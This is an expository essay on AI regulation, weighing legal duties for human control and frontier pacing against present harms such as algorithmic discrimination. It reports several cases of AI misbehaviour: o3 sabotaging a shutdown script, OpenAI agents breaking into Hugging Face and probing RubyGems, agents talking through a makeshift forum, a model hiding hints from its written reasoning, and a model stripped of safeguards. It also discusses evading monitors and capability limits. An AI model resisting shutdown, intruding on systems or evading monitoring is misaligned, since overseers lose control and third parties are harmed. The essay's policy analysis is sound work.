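A legislature can correct a poor fairness standard later, but only while people can still find and repair mistakes. Human control of AI is like free elections in this way, because a country that loses free elections may also lose the ability to correct its other mistakes.

Even so, a precondition for other laws does not deserve unlimited resources. A regulator with $100 million might spend the first $10 million on tests that halve a serious danger. The last $10 million might only reduce the chance of a catastrophe from one in a billion to one in two billion, and would do far more good spent on investigating wrongly refused benefits. The argument supports securing a minimum of control early, but not putting every measure against catastrophe ahead of every measure against discrimination.

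A legal duty to keep AI under human control also has to make the people in charge answerable to courts and voters. A company or government that could redirect every powerful AI system might use those systems against everyone else, and better technical control would make this easier.

### Oversight duties, red lines and limits on development

The mildest legal form of control is an oversight duty, which requires an organisation to have competent people who can follow what a system is doing, override its decisions and shut it down. Several laws already contain one. An inspector could test the ability to shut a system down by ordering a shutdown while a company's AI agents are working and timing how long the last copy takes to stop.

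An off switch for an AI system may not work reliably. In 2025 the safety group Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 model some mathematics problems and warned it that a script would shut it down. The model interfered with the script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. People can also be too slow to use a switch that works. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes, which cost the firm more than $460 million. The staff could have switched the software off, but they did not understand in time what had gone wrong.

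A red line is a prohibition on a particular behaviour or use of AI, whatever its purpose. The computer scientist Stuart Russell suggested several to a US Senate subcommittee in 2023. He wanted a mandatory off switch for systems that copy themselves or break into other computers, and wanted regulators to take such systems off the market. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. The call left the exact list to governments, but its organisers gave examples such as AI control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance and self-replication.

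Red lines suit international law because governments can agree on a few prohibitions even when they disagree about other rules. It is harder to prove before release that a system will not cross one. If a system crosses no line in n independent tests, the true rate at which it crosses them could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. A developer would need about three million clean tests to show a rate below one in a million, and a system with that rate would still cross a line 100 times, on average, in 100 million tasks. Red lines therefore need monitoring after release and penalties that companies know about beforehand.

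The strictest form of catastrophe prevention limits what companies may build. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely, and strong public support for doing so. Enforcing such a ban across borders would probably mean tracking AI chips and inspecting data centres, since a government cannot rely on a rival's promise. The leading companies reject a ban, but in late 2026 their leaders proposed milder limits.

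### Amodei's outline for legislation

In September, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in safety was no longer enough, and that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up (Amodei, 2026). Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, quotes Amodei's worry that within 6–12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet, but doubts that the proposed measures address that risk.

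At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made the proposal more specific. It outlines a law for frontier developers with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies with employee-level access, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The government could block risky training. After training a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster and faster with little human involvement.

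Amodei still opposes a pause. He argues that it would be infeasible, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that good choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism instead of arguing for it. The complaint is important because the outline depends on the risks being manageable at a slower pace, and if they are not, the law would only postpone the disaster.

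Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of its own. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on making future AI more capable. Amodei also announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) adds that the 14-day wait could grow longer over time.

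A wait of this kind delays research by less than the length of the wait, because the company can continue its research with the previous model. If the new model makes research s times as fast, a wait of D days delays research by D × (1 − 1/s) days. With a model that doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait causes a delay of 7 days, and the proposed legal wait causes one of 30 to 45 days. With a model that makes research only 20 percent faster, the delays are about 2 days and 10 to 15 days.

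Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's offer hopelessly inadequate. He had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He now thinks slowing to 85 is a more accurate comparison, and he wants the car to stop. Anthropic's waits would total only 84 days over the six further model generations he imagines.

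He is right if the purpose is to slow progress. But the wait also gives evaluators time to examine a new model before it can influence its successor, and it helps that two weeks of inspection might delay progress by only two days. Nobody has established whether evaluators can find a hidden flaw in 14 days. A regulator would also have to decide what counts as capability research. Work on making a model follow instructions better, for example, can make it both safer and more useful.

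### OpenAI's limits and the search for a yardstick

On 30 November OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that keeping people in charge is both the reason to build AI and the reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Their two principles are that these limits should evolve over time and that a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before it passes each new threshold. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

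Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh, since a limit that rises only when a company proves that its safeguards work could stop a company that cannot prove it. But as Constantin points out, Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Until somebody settles these points, a company could approve its own safeguards and continue.

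Any such limit needs a measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommends perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p<sub>i</sub>),

where p<sub>i</sub> is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, so it is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better. Researchers usually report the logarithm, known as the loss. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's internal source code, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7.

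Pachocki thinks better prediction is the main source of the intelligence that other training methods use. The measure has some advantages over training compute, which became a poor guide once developers found more efficient methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate to be one of several measures. He quotes an employee of the evaluation group METR who doubts that it is exactly the right one but prefers it to compute for the same reason.

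Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published his company's loss figures and welcomed shared measures, but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The most basic is that loss covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It misses reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for solving problems and behaving well.

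凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports the figures behind this objection. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on the overall capability measure Anthropic used. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also thinks companies could easily evade the limit by changing their training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. Finally, the limit would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic also points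 out that companies could find better training methods while a limit holds.

Loss depends on the test text and on how a company divides it into tokens, so figures from two companies are not directly comparable. To make them comparable, a neutral body would have to hold a secret test text and measure every model in the same way. Perplexity also cannot measure how far a model exceeds human ability. In 2022 Shlegeris and colleagues found that even small language models predicted the next token better than people did, although people were far more capable at almost everything else.

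Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes related figures: the share of AI research that AI does itself, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Using several measures makes the limit harder to evade, but it also gives companies more to argue about when the measures disagree, so a law would have to specify which one triggers the limit.

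### When the overseer cannot do the job

Lawmakers who require human control assume that people can exercise it. Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people often cannot. They tend to follow a computer's advice when it is wrong, and when they overrule it, they often replace good advice with their own mistakes or prejudices. Green argues that such policies also make matters worse by letting agencies adopt faulty software and blame the official who was supposed to catch its errors.

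A person who reviews a tool's decisions can add more mistakes than she corrects. In 1,000 cases, a tool that is wrong 5 percent of the time makes 50 mistakes. If the reviewer corrects 30 percent of these but also overturns 2 percent of the correct decisions, she fixes 15 mistakes and adds 19. To help, she would have to overturn fewer than 1.6 percent of the correct decisions. A more accurate tool is harder to improve on case by case. If the tool were wrong only 1 percent of the time, the limit would be 0.3 percent.

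Not all the evidence supports Green. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a child welfare office in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced wrong risk scores. Staff were more likely to overrule the wrong scores than the correct ones, probably because they had other information about the families. Green would require an agency to show by experiment that its form of oversight works before using the software, which is a better rule than simply putting a person in charge.

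Green's objection applies more to reviewing individual decisions than to the power to stop a whole system. A person who cannot tell which of 1,000 loan decisions are wrong may still see from the totals that something is wrong and switch the software off. But for the most capable agents, even knowing when to do this depends on monitoring that is becoming less reliable. A law that only assigned a human overseer to such agents would repeat the mistake Green describes, with more at stake.

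### Resilience instead of limits

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a broader objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adapt slowly and are cautious about using new tools where mistakes are dangerous. They focus on how much power people give AI systems, and people can limit that power with familiar methods such as audits, access controls and circuit breakers.

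They want governments to invest in resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. An AI model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is advertising a product or stealing passwords. An email provider has a better chance of stopping the fraud, whoever wrote the message. Restrictions on the models would be difficult to enforce and could leave the technology in the hands of a few companies, so that one failure or abuse would affect everyone.

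Resilience protects people even if a dangerous model escapes every control or comes from a country without any. Better hospitals and secure computers are also useful if the catastrophe never happens. But slow adoption protects people only from systems that must be adopted before they can do harm, and Hugging Face had not chosen to use the OpenAI agents that broke into its systems. Recovery also depends on courts, companies and governments still working after a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor think a catastrophe that destroys these institutions is unlikely enough that drastic limits would do more harm than good, while Amodei and Altman think it is likely enough to justify limits. Both sides can still agree on incident reports and better computer security.

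### Who gains from a speed limit?

Some critics suspect that leading companies support regulation because it protects them from smaller competitors. A safety requirement that costs $20 million a year takes 0.1 percent of revenue at a company that earns $20 billion, but 40 percent at one that earns $50 million. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition can worsen the risks, but he notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. He also doubts that the industry should police itself. According to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, the November proposals got a cool reception outside Anthropic.

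In 2023 OpenAI's leaders asked governments not to apply standards meant for superintelligence to much weaker technology, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. Exempting weaker systems spares small companies, but it also spares large companies' everyday products, including those that might discriminate or mislead.

The proposed measures would affect competition in different ways. A waiting period only for models that advance the frontier would restrain the leader and let others catch up. A rule that forbids every company to train a model stronger than its current best would preserve the leader's advantage. Requiring expensive audits of every company would favour large ones. A legislature can therefore judge, rule by rule, whether the charge of self-interest holds. It should also give the power to set limits and choose evaluators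 to people the companies do not pay, because a leading company that writes the details can turn even a sensible rule into a barrier to rivals.

### People whom AI systems already harm

Those who would address present harms first can cite documented cases instead of relying on forecasts. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused more than 20,000 families of childcare benefits fraud and demanded repayments that ruined many of them. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the authority used a self-learning model to choose applications for closer checks, and the model raised the risk scores of applicants without Dutch citizenship. A civil servant then reviewed the high-risk cases without being told why the model had chosen them. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

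The case weakens the claim that ordinary failures can wait because people can correct them later. The institutions needed to correct them existed throughout, but for years they did not work for these families. Some of the damage was also permanent. Child protection authorities placed more than a thousand children of affected parents in care, and later compensation could not restore the time these parents and children lost together.

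Markets do not protect people in this position either. Credit-scoring companies sell to lenders, not applicants. A lender that refuses a reliable borrower loses some profit, but the harm of being unable to buy a home falls on the borrower's family. Applicants usually cannot choose another scoring system, and they cannot see how the system treated similar people. Benefit claimants have even less choice. Technical progress is no substitute, since more capable models did only weakly better on tests of bias.

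AI law may still be needed in the many countries that already outlaw discrimination, because a ban protects people only if somebody enforces it. In April 2025 President Trump told US federal agencies to give the lowest priority to cases of disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice disadvantages one group. Most discrimination by software takes this form, because it can happen without anyone intending it. An applicant can still sue, but she will rarely have the data to show what happened to other applicants.

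### Fairness in numbers

Writing a new duty means deciding what fairness requires. The lender's software in the earlier example made errors at the same rates in both groups, but its flags were correct less often in group B. Suppose the lender adjusts the software until, in each group, it finds 80 percent of future defaulters and 80 percent of its flags are correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
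| People who would default | 50 | 20 |
| People who would repay | 50 | 80 |
| Defaulters the software flags | 40 | 16 |
| Reliable borrowers it flags by mistake | 10 | 4 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| Share of reliable borrowers flagged by mistake | 20% | 5% |

A flag now means the same thing in both groups, but a reliable borrower in group A is four times as likely to lose a loan by mistake. The lender does not have to be biased for this to happen. If p is the share of a group who would default, d the share of defaulters the software finds and v the share of its flags that are correct, then the share of reliable borrowers it flags by mistake is

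[p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − v)/v] × d.

If d and v are the same for both groups, the result can be equal only if p is also equal or the software makes no false accusations. To bring group A's result down to 5 percent without making its flags less accurate, the lender could find only 20 percent of that group's defaulters. The software would also fail the 80 percent rule of thumb from American employment law if an employer used it to reject applicants, because it would accept 50 people from group A and 80 from group B, a ratio of 62.5 percent.

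In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that helped Florida judges estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9 percent of Black defendants and 23.5 percent of white defendants as higher risk. The company that made COMPAS replied that its scores were about equally accurate for both groups. ProPublica and the company were both broadly right, because they were measuring different things.

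A legislature could choose a definition based on whom a mistake would hurt. If a false alarm puts someone in jail, the rate of false alarms deserves the most weight. If the tool offers extra help, missing someone who needs it may be worse than a false alarm. A law could also require companies to look for more accurate tools, since accuracy reduces the conflict. If 95 percent of the lender's flags were correct and it still found 80 percent of defaulters, the mistaken flags would fall to about 4 percent in group A and 1 percent in group B.

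None of these definitions corrects bad data. COMPAS predicts arrests, which depend partly on where police patrol, and people charged higher interest because of past discrimination may default more often as a result. No formula can determine whether the 50 and the 20 are facts about the borrowers or partly the result of earlier unfairness, so someone has to decide.

### What an explanation can do

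An explanation helps someone who wants to challenge a decision. In February 2025 the European Union's highest court ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who could not get a mobile phone contract worth about €10 a month because an automated check had rated her a poor credit risk. The court held that she had a right to learn, in terms she could understand, which of her data the check had used and how, and that giving her a complicated formula would not be enough.

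A true explanation can still omit an important factor. For example, a loan applicant might score 560 points when she needs 600. She would gain the missing 40 if she earned $10,000 more, owed $2,000 less or lived in another neighbourhood. The lender can truthfully tell her about her income and debts but omit the neighbourhood, which may correlate closely with race. A law could require the lender to list every important factor, but if the system combines thousands of them, there may be no short list to give. A regulator also needs data on many applicants to see whether the lender treats groups differently, because even a complete account of one decision does not show this.

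Explanations do not always improve oversight either. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a statistical model. Those who could see how the model worked were less able to notice and correct its large mistakes, apparently because the details overwhelmed them. Language models' explanations of themselves may also be inaccurate. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, researchers added hints to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to reach its answer, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

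A duty to explain is most useful when combined with a right of appeal to someone who can change the decision. For simple scoring systems, an explanation can expose wrong data, such as a debt the applicant has already paid. Where nobody can give a faithful explanation, a legislature could forbid using the system for serious decisions, or require evidence from tests that it treats people correctly.

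### Do the two agendas compete?

The dispute became bitter in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in large AI experiments. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that imagined future dangers were drawing attention away from workers and minorities whom companies were already harming. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in survey experiments with 10,800 people. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence about public opinion, but legislatures have limited time and regulators have limited budgets, so work on catastrophic risk could still displace work on present harms.

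Legal scholars who have studied both kinds of harm argue that regulators should address both. In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), Noam Kolt writes that policymakers have a responsibility to deal with fairness, privacy and accountability as well as rare disasters. He thought regulators were neglecting the disasters, and that companies would not prevent them because they compete to build the most capable system and because the harm would fall on society. The second reason applies equally to present harms, such as a lender wrongly refusing an applicant. Disasters have received much more political attention since Kolt wrote, so in some countries his argument about neglect may now favour prioritising present harms.

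Kolt proposes five principles for preventing disasters. Governments should anticipate large-scale harm, use a variety of measures, choose measures they can scale up, keep experimenting, and give worst-case outcomes more weight. The advice to use a variety of measures fits badly with building a law on a single foundation. If two safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time and are independent, both will fail together only 1 percent of the time. If both rely on the same company's reports, they may fail together nearly 10 percent of the time.

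In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin argue that many of AI's harms, which range from discrimination to human extinction, involve the same unsolved problem of making AI systems pursue their goals while respecting human values. They want governments to regulate AI as a technology, starting during research and development, as well as regulating its separate uses. One of their examples would not have been covered by a rule about hiring or lending software. Researchers spent about $200 to remove the safeguards from a Meta model that had cost an estimated $5 million to train, and the model then gave advice on recreating the 1918 influenza virus.

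Present harms and catastrophic risks only partly share a cause. The Dutch tax authority's model did roughly what officials wanted, and the injustice came from their instructions and their refusal to listen, so better alignment research would not have helped those families. A perfect fairness law, in turn, would not stop an AI agent from escaping a test environment. Arbel and colleagues make a strong case for regulating both kinds of harm, but a weaker case that the same rules can address both.

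Some tools help with both present harms and catastrophic risks. Records of what a system did can help a rejected applicant prove discrimination and help an investigator find out how an agent escaped. Incident reports, independent testers and whistleblower protection also serve both purposes. But the specialists are only partly interchangeable, because a lawyer who investigates hiring cases can't easily test a model's knowledge of viruses. Moving her to a frontier safety office would harm job applicants and do little to prevent a pandemic.

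Preventing catastrophe and reducing present harms conflict most directly over privacy. To catch a user who is designing a weapon, a company may have to scan millions of private conversations and keep some of them. A legislature can limit this conflict, but not eliminate it, by allowing scans only for a few extreme dangers and requiring the company to delete everything else quickly.

Political bargaining can create an unnecessary conflict between preventing catastrophe and addressing present harms. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the change of control in Congress in January 2027 to improve the prospects for federal AI legislation. Companies that dislike state discrimination laws may offer to support a national safety law if it overrides those laws. Under such a deal, job applicants would lose legal rights in exchange for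 protection against catastrophe, although a duty to test frontier models does not require any state to stop protecting them.

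## What have lawmakers put first?

Some legislatures have put fundamental rights first in AI law, while others have started with catastrophic risk, fair treatment of individuals or control of political content. The table compares the main texts as they stood in early December 2026. For the EU, the maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts.

| Text | Anchor | Who has duties | How officials check | Largest penalty |
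|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned uses (since February 2025) | Fundamental rights | Sellers and users of AI systems | National authorities investigate | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses (from December 2027) | Health, safety and fundamental rights | Mostly sellers, with some duties for users | Most companies assess themselves, and national authorities can inspect | €15 million or 3% |
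| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models (enforceable since August 2026) | Large-scale risks | Developers | The European Commission demands information and evaluates models | €15 million or 3% |
| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | Catastrophic risk | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Published frameworks, incident reports, whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
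| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Catastrophic risk | Large frontier developers | Similar, with a new office in the state's financial regulator | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | Fair treatment in important decisions | Developers and users of decision software | The attorney general investigates | $20,000 per violation |
| UK principles (2023) | Five principles of equal rank | Existing regulators | Each regulator's existing powers | None of their own |
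| China's generative AI measures (since August 2023) | State security and control of content | Providers of public services | Security assessments, registration, test questions | Suspension, and fines under other laws |
| South Korea's framework act (since January 2026) | Trust, together with industrial growth | AI companies | A ministry investigates | 30 million won, about $20,000 |
| Council of Europe convention (opened in 2024) | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Governments | Governments report to one another | None |

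The penalties differ far more than the aims. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the EU's 3 percent comes to $600 million. One violation of SB 53 would cost it at most $1 million, or 0.005 percent of revenue.

### The EU's postponed fairness rules

The EU AI Act became law in August 2024. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring and, with narrow exceptions, software that infers employees' emotions. For high-risk uses, which include hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, it requires risk management, suitable data, records and human oversight.

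The high-risk duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them because the technical standards were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices. Before using a high-risk system, some organisations will also have to assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is still collecting comments on a draft form for this assessment.

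The rules for general-purpose models are already in force, although legislators added them late. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to test them, reduce large-scale risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI set out how its practices match the code.

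The EU drafted its rules on unfair decisions first but will enforce them more than a year after its rules on frontier models. This order resulted from delays and bargaining, not from a judgement that catastrophe matters more. In the meantime, a rejected job applicant in the EU can rely on older discrimination and data protection law.

### How Colorado changed its fairness law

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was the clearest American attempt to build AI law on fairness. It would have required developers and users of AI in areas such as hiring, lending and housing to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The state postponed the law, then repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The original never took effect (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026), and the replacement is narrower.

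PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the change as a shift in focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes, but the main remaining duties are procedural. A company must tell people when software materially influences an important decision, explain an unfavourable result and offer a meaningful human review.

Letting people ask for a review of a decision avoids having to choose among incompatible definitions of fairness. It also puts more of the work on the person who was denied a job or loan, because she has to request the review. A review can correct a wrong income figure in her file, but like an explanation of a single decision, it is unlikely to reveal discrimination against a whole group.

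The attorney general's office has said it will focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects that this promise is not binding. Its *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) ask for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties, and for an estimate of what the rules would cost. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement is suspended anyway, because Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the original law in April.

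### Britain, South Korea and the Council of Europe

In a 2023 paper, the British government asked existing regulators to apply five principles to AI: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest a decision. It did not put these principles in a statute. A financial regulator can apply them to a bank's lending software under powers it already has, but no regulator has similar powers over a frontier model that its developer has not yet put to any particular use. AISI tests such models, but only with the companies' consent. Its findings on monitoring show that voluntary access can produce valuable evidence, although a company with something to hide could refuse.

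South Korea's act covers much of what the EU's does. Companies must label AI-generated content, arrange human oversight of "high-impact" systems in fields such as health care and lending, and manage the risks of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Since the largest fine is about $20,000, the act's effect on big companies will depend mostly on official orders and publicity.

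The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. It takes effect after five ratifications, at least three by the organisation's members. The treaty requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they or companies acting for them use AI, and to consider banning uses incompatible with those values. Governments can choose how to address risks from other private companies, and the treaty exempts national security. Its broad values allowed countries as different as the United States and Norway to sign, but they leave almost every practical decision to national law.

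### China's controls on content

China's 2023 measures on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that could subvert the state. They also forbid discrimination and require providers to respect privacy and intellectual property. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

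The technical standard for these assessments is unusually specific. It requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of a sample of answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should not answer and no more than 5 percent of the questions it should answer. An inspector can check these figures easily. But the standard mostly tests what a chatbot says, so an agent that answers every question correctly could still break into another company's computers.

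China may soon emphasize that kind of danger more. In November 2026 the news site ifeng reported that the country's economic planning agency would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The agency has not decided which dangers the law will put first.

### Why frontier laws begin with disclosure

California's legislature first passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to build in a way to shut their models down and to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. They recommended transparency and outside verification, and a year after the veto Newsom signed SB 53, a weaker law. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.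 The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. AI Law Tracker lists it as taking effect on 1 January 2027.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it tests for such risks and what it will do about them. It can be fined for breaking its own framework or making misleading statements about the danger. The law otherwise leaves the developer mostly free to decide how much safety is enough.

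Lawmakers put disclosure first partly because it was what governors would sign, but the choice also makes regulatory sense. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, points out that governments could buy earlier technologies and test them. A regulator can crash a car to see whether the passengers would survive, and most of the relevant physics is public. Frontier AI companies, however, hold most of the knowledge of how their models work, and their employees have promised to keep it secret. A legislature that requires information first can write better limits later, and a mistaken disclosure rule usually does less harm than a mistaken ban.

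According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI by July 2025.

### From a framework to a better rule

Disclosure improves the law only if several steps work in turn. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to keep agents inside a test environment during cybersecurity tests. An agent escapes, and the developer reports how it happened. The regulator finds the same faulty design at two other companies, and then it or the legislature requires a better one.

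The process can fail at the first step if a company writes a vague framework. Officials can enforce a promise to test monitoring every three months more easily than a promise to test it "regularly". SB 53 also lets a company change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A law that mainly enforces companies' own promises therefore gives them a reason to promise less. Publicity works against this, since customers and journalists can compare frameworks.

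Lawmakers also have to define which incidents are serious. The EU's definition, quoted in DLA Piper (2025), covers deaths and serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights. Companies have complained that many of these terms are vague. The definition does not mention hacking, but companies that sign the code of practice are asked to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. California's threshold is higher in one respect, because a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would have to qualify on other grounds, for example if the model had deceived its developer to get around monitoring and shown a greater catastrophic risk.

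Companies can take advantage of this uncertainty. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* found that the company had filed no official report on an incident in May. According to independent researchers, OpenAI agents had targeted the software registry RubyGems and looked for ways to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. It also did not report an incident in which its agents used a German-language website as a makeshift discussion forum. Neither omission proves a violation, since the incidents may not have met the legal definition of serious. But the regulator learned about the RubyGems incident only after outsiders had investigated, and a reporting duty should keep it from having to rely on them.

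Penalties also affect whether a company reports an incident. Suppose reporting leads to an investigation that costs the company $5 million. If the largest fine for silence is $1 million, a company that cares only about money will stay silent even if it is sure to be caught. If the fine is $600 million, a 1 percent chance of being caught is enough to make reporting cheaper. The Commission also tries to reduce what companies lose by reporting. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that a report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing.

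The number of incident reports is a poor measure of danger. If a company has 100 incidents a year, notices 40 and considers a quarter of those serious, it reports 10. If better monitoring lets it notice 80 the next year, it reports 20, although its systems are no more dangerous. A regulator that took the increase as a sign that safety was declining would discourage companies from looking for problems. Regulators need to know how each company searches for incidents as well as how many it finds.

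Finally, someone must act on the reports. From 2027, California's emergency services office will publish an anonymised yearly summary of them, and another state agency will recommend changes to the law's definitions. The legislature does not have to consider either. The EU has more power to respond, because the Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk without waiting for a new law.

### The first months of enforcement

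The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that the office asked how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor the models after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that officials asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Many companies had published only a sketchy summary of their training data, or none. Publishing that summary is one of the Act's simplest disclosure duties, so companies probably won't comply with the harder ones automatically.

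The main test concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents broke into outside organisations during the summer. Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Office found the documents insufficient and demanded more. In November the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor, so AISI's findings may already be influencing enforcement.

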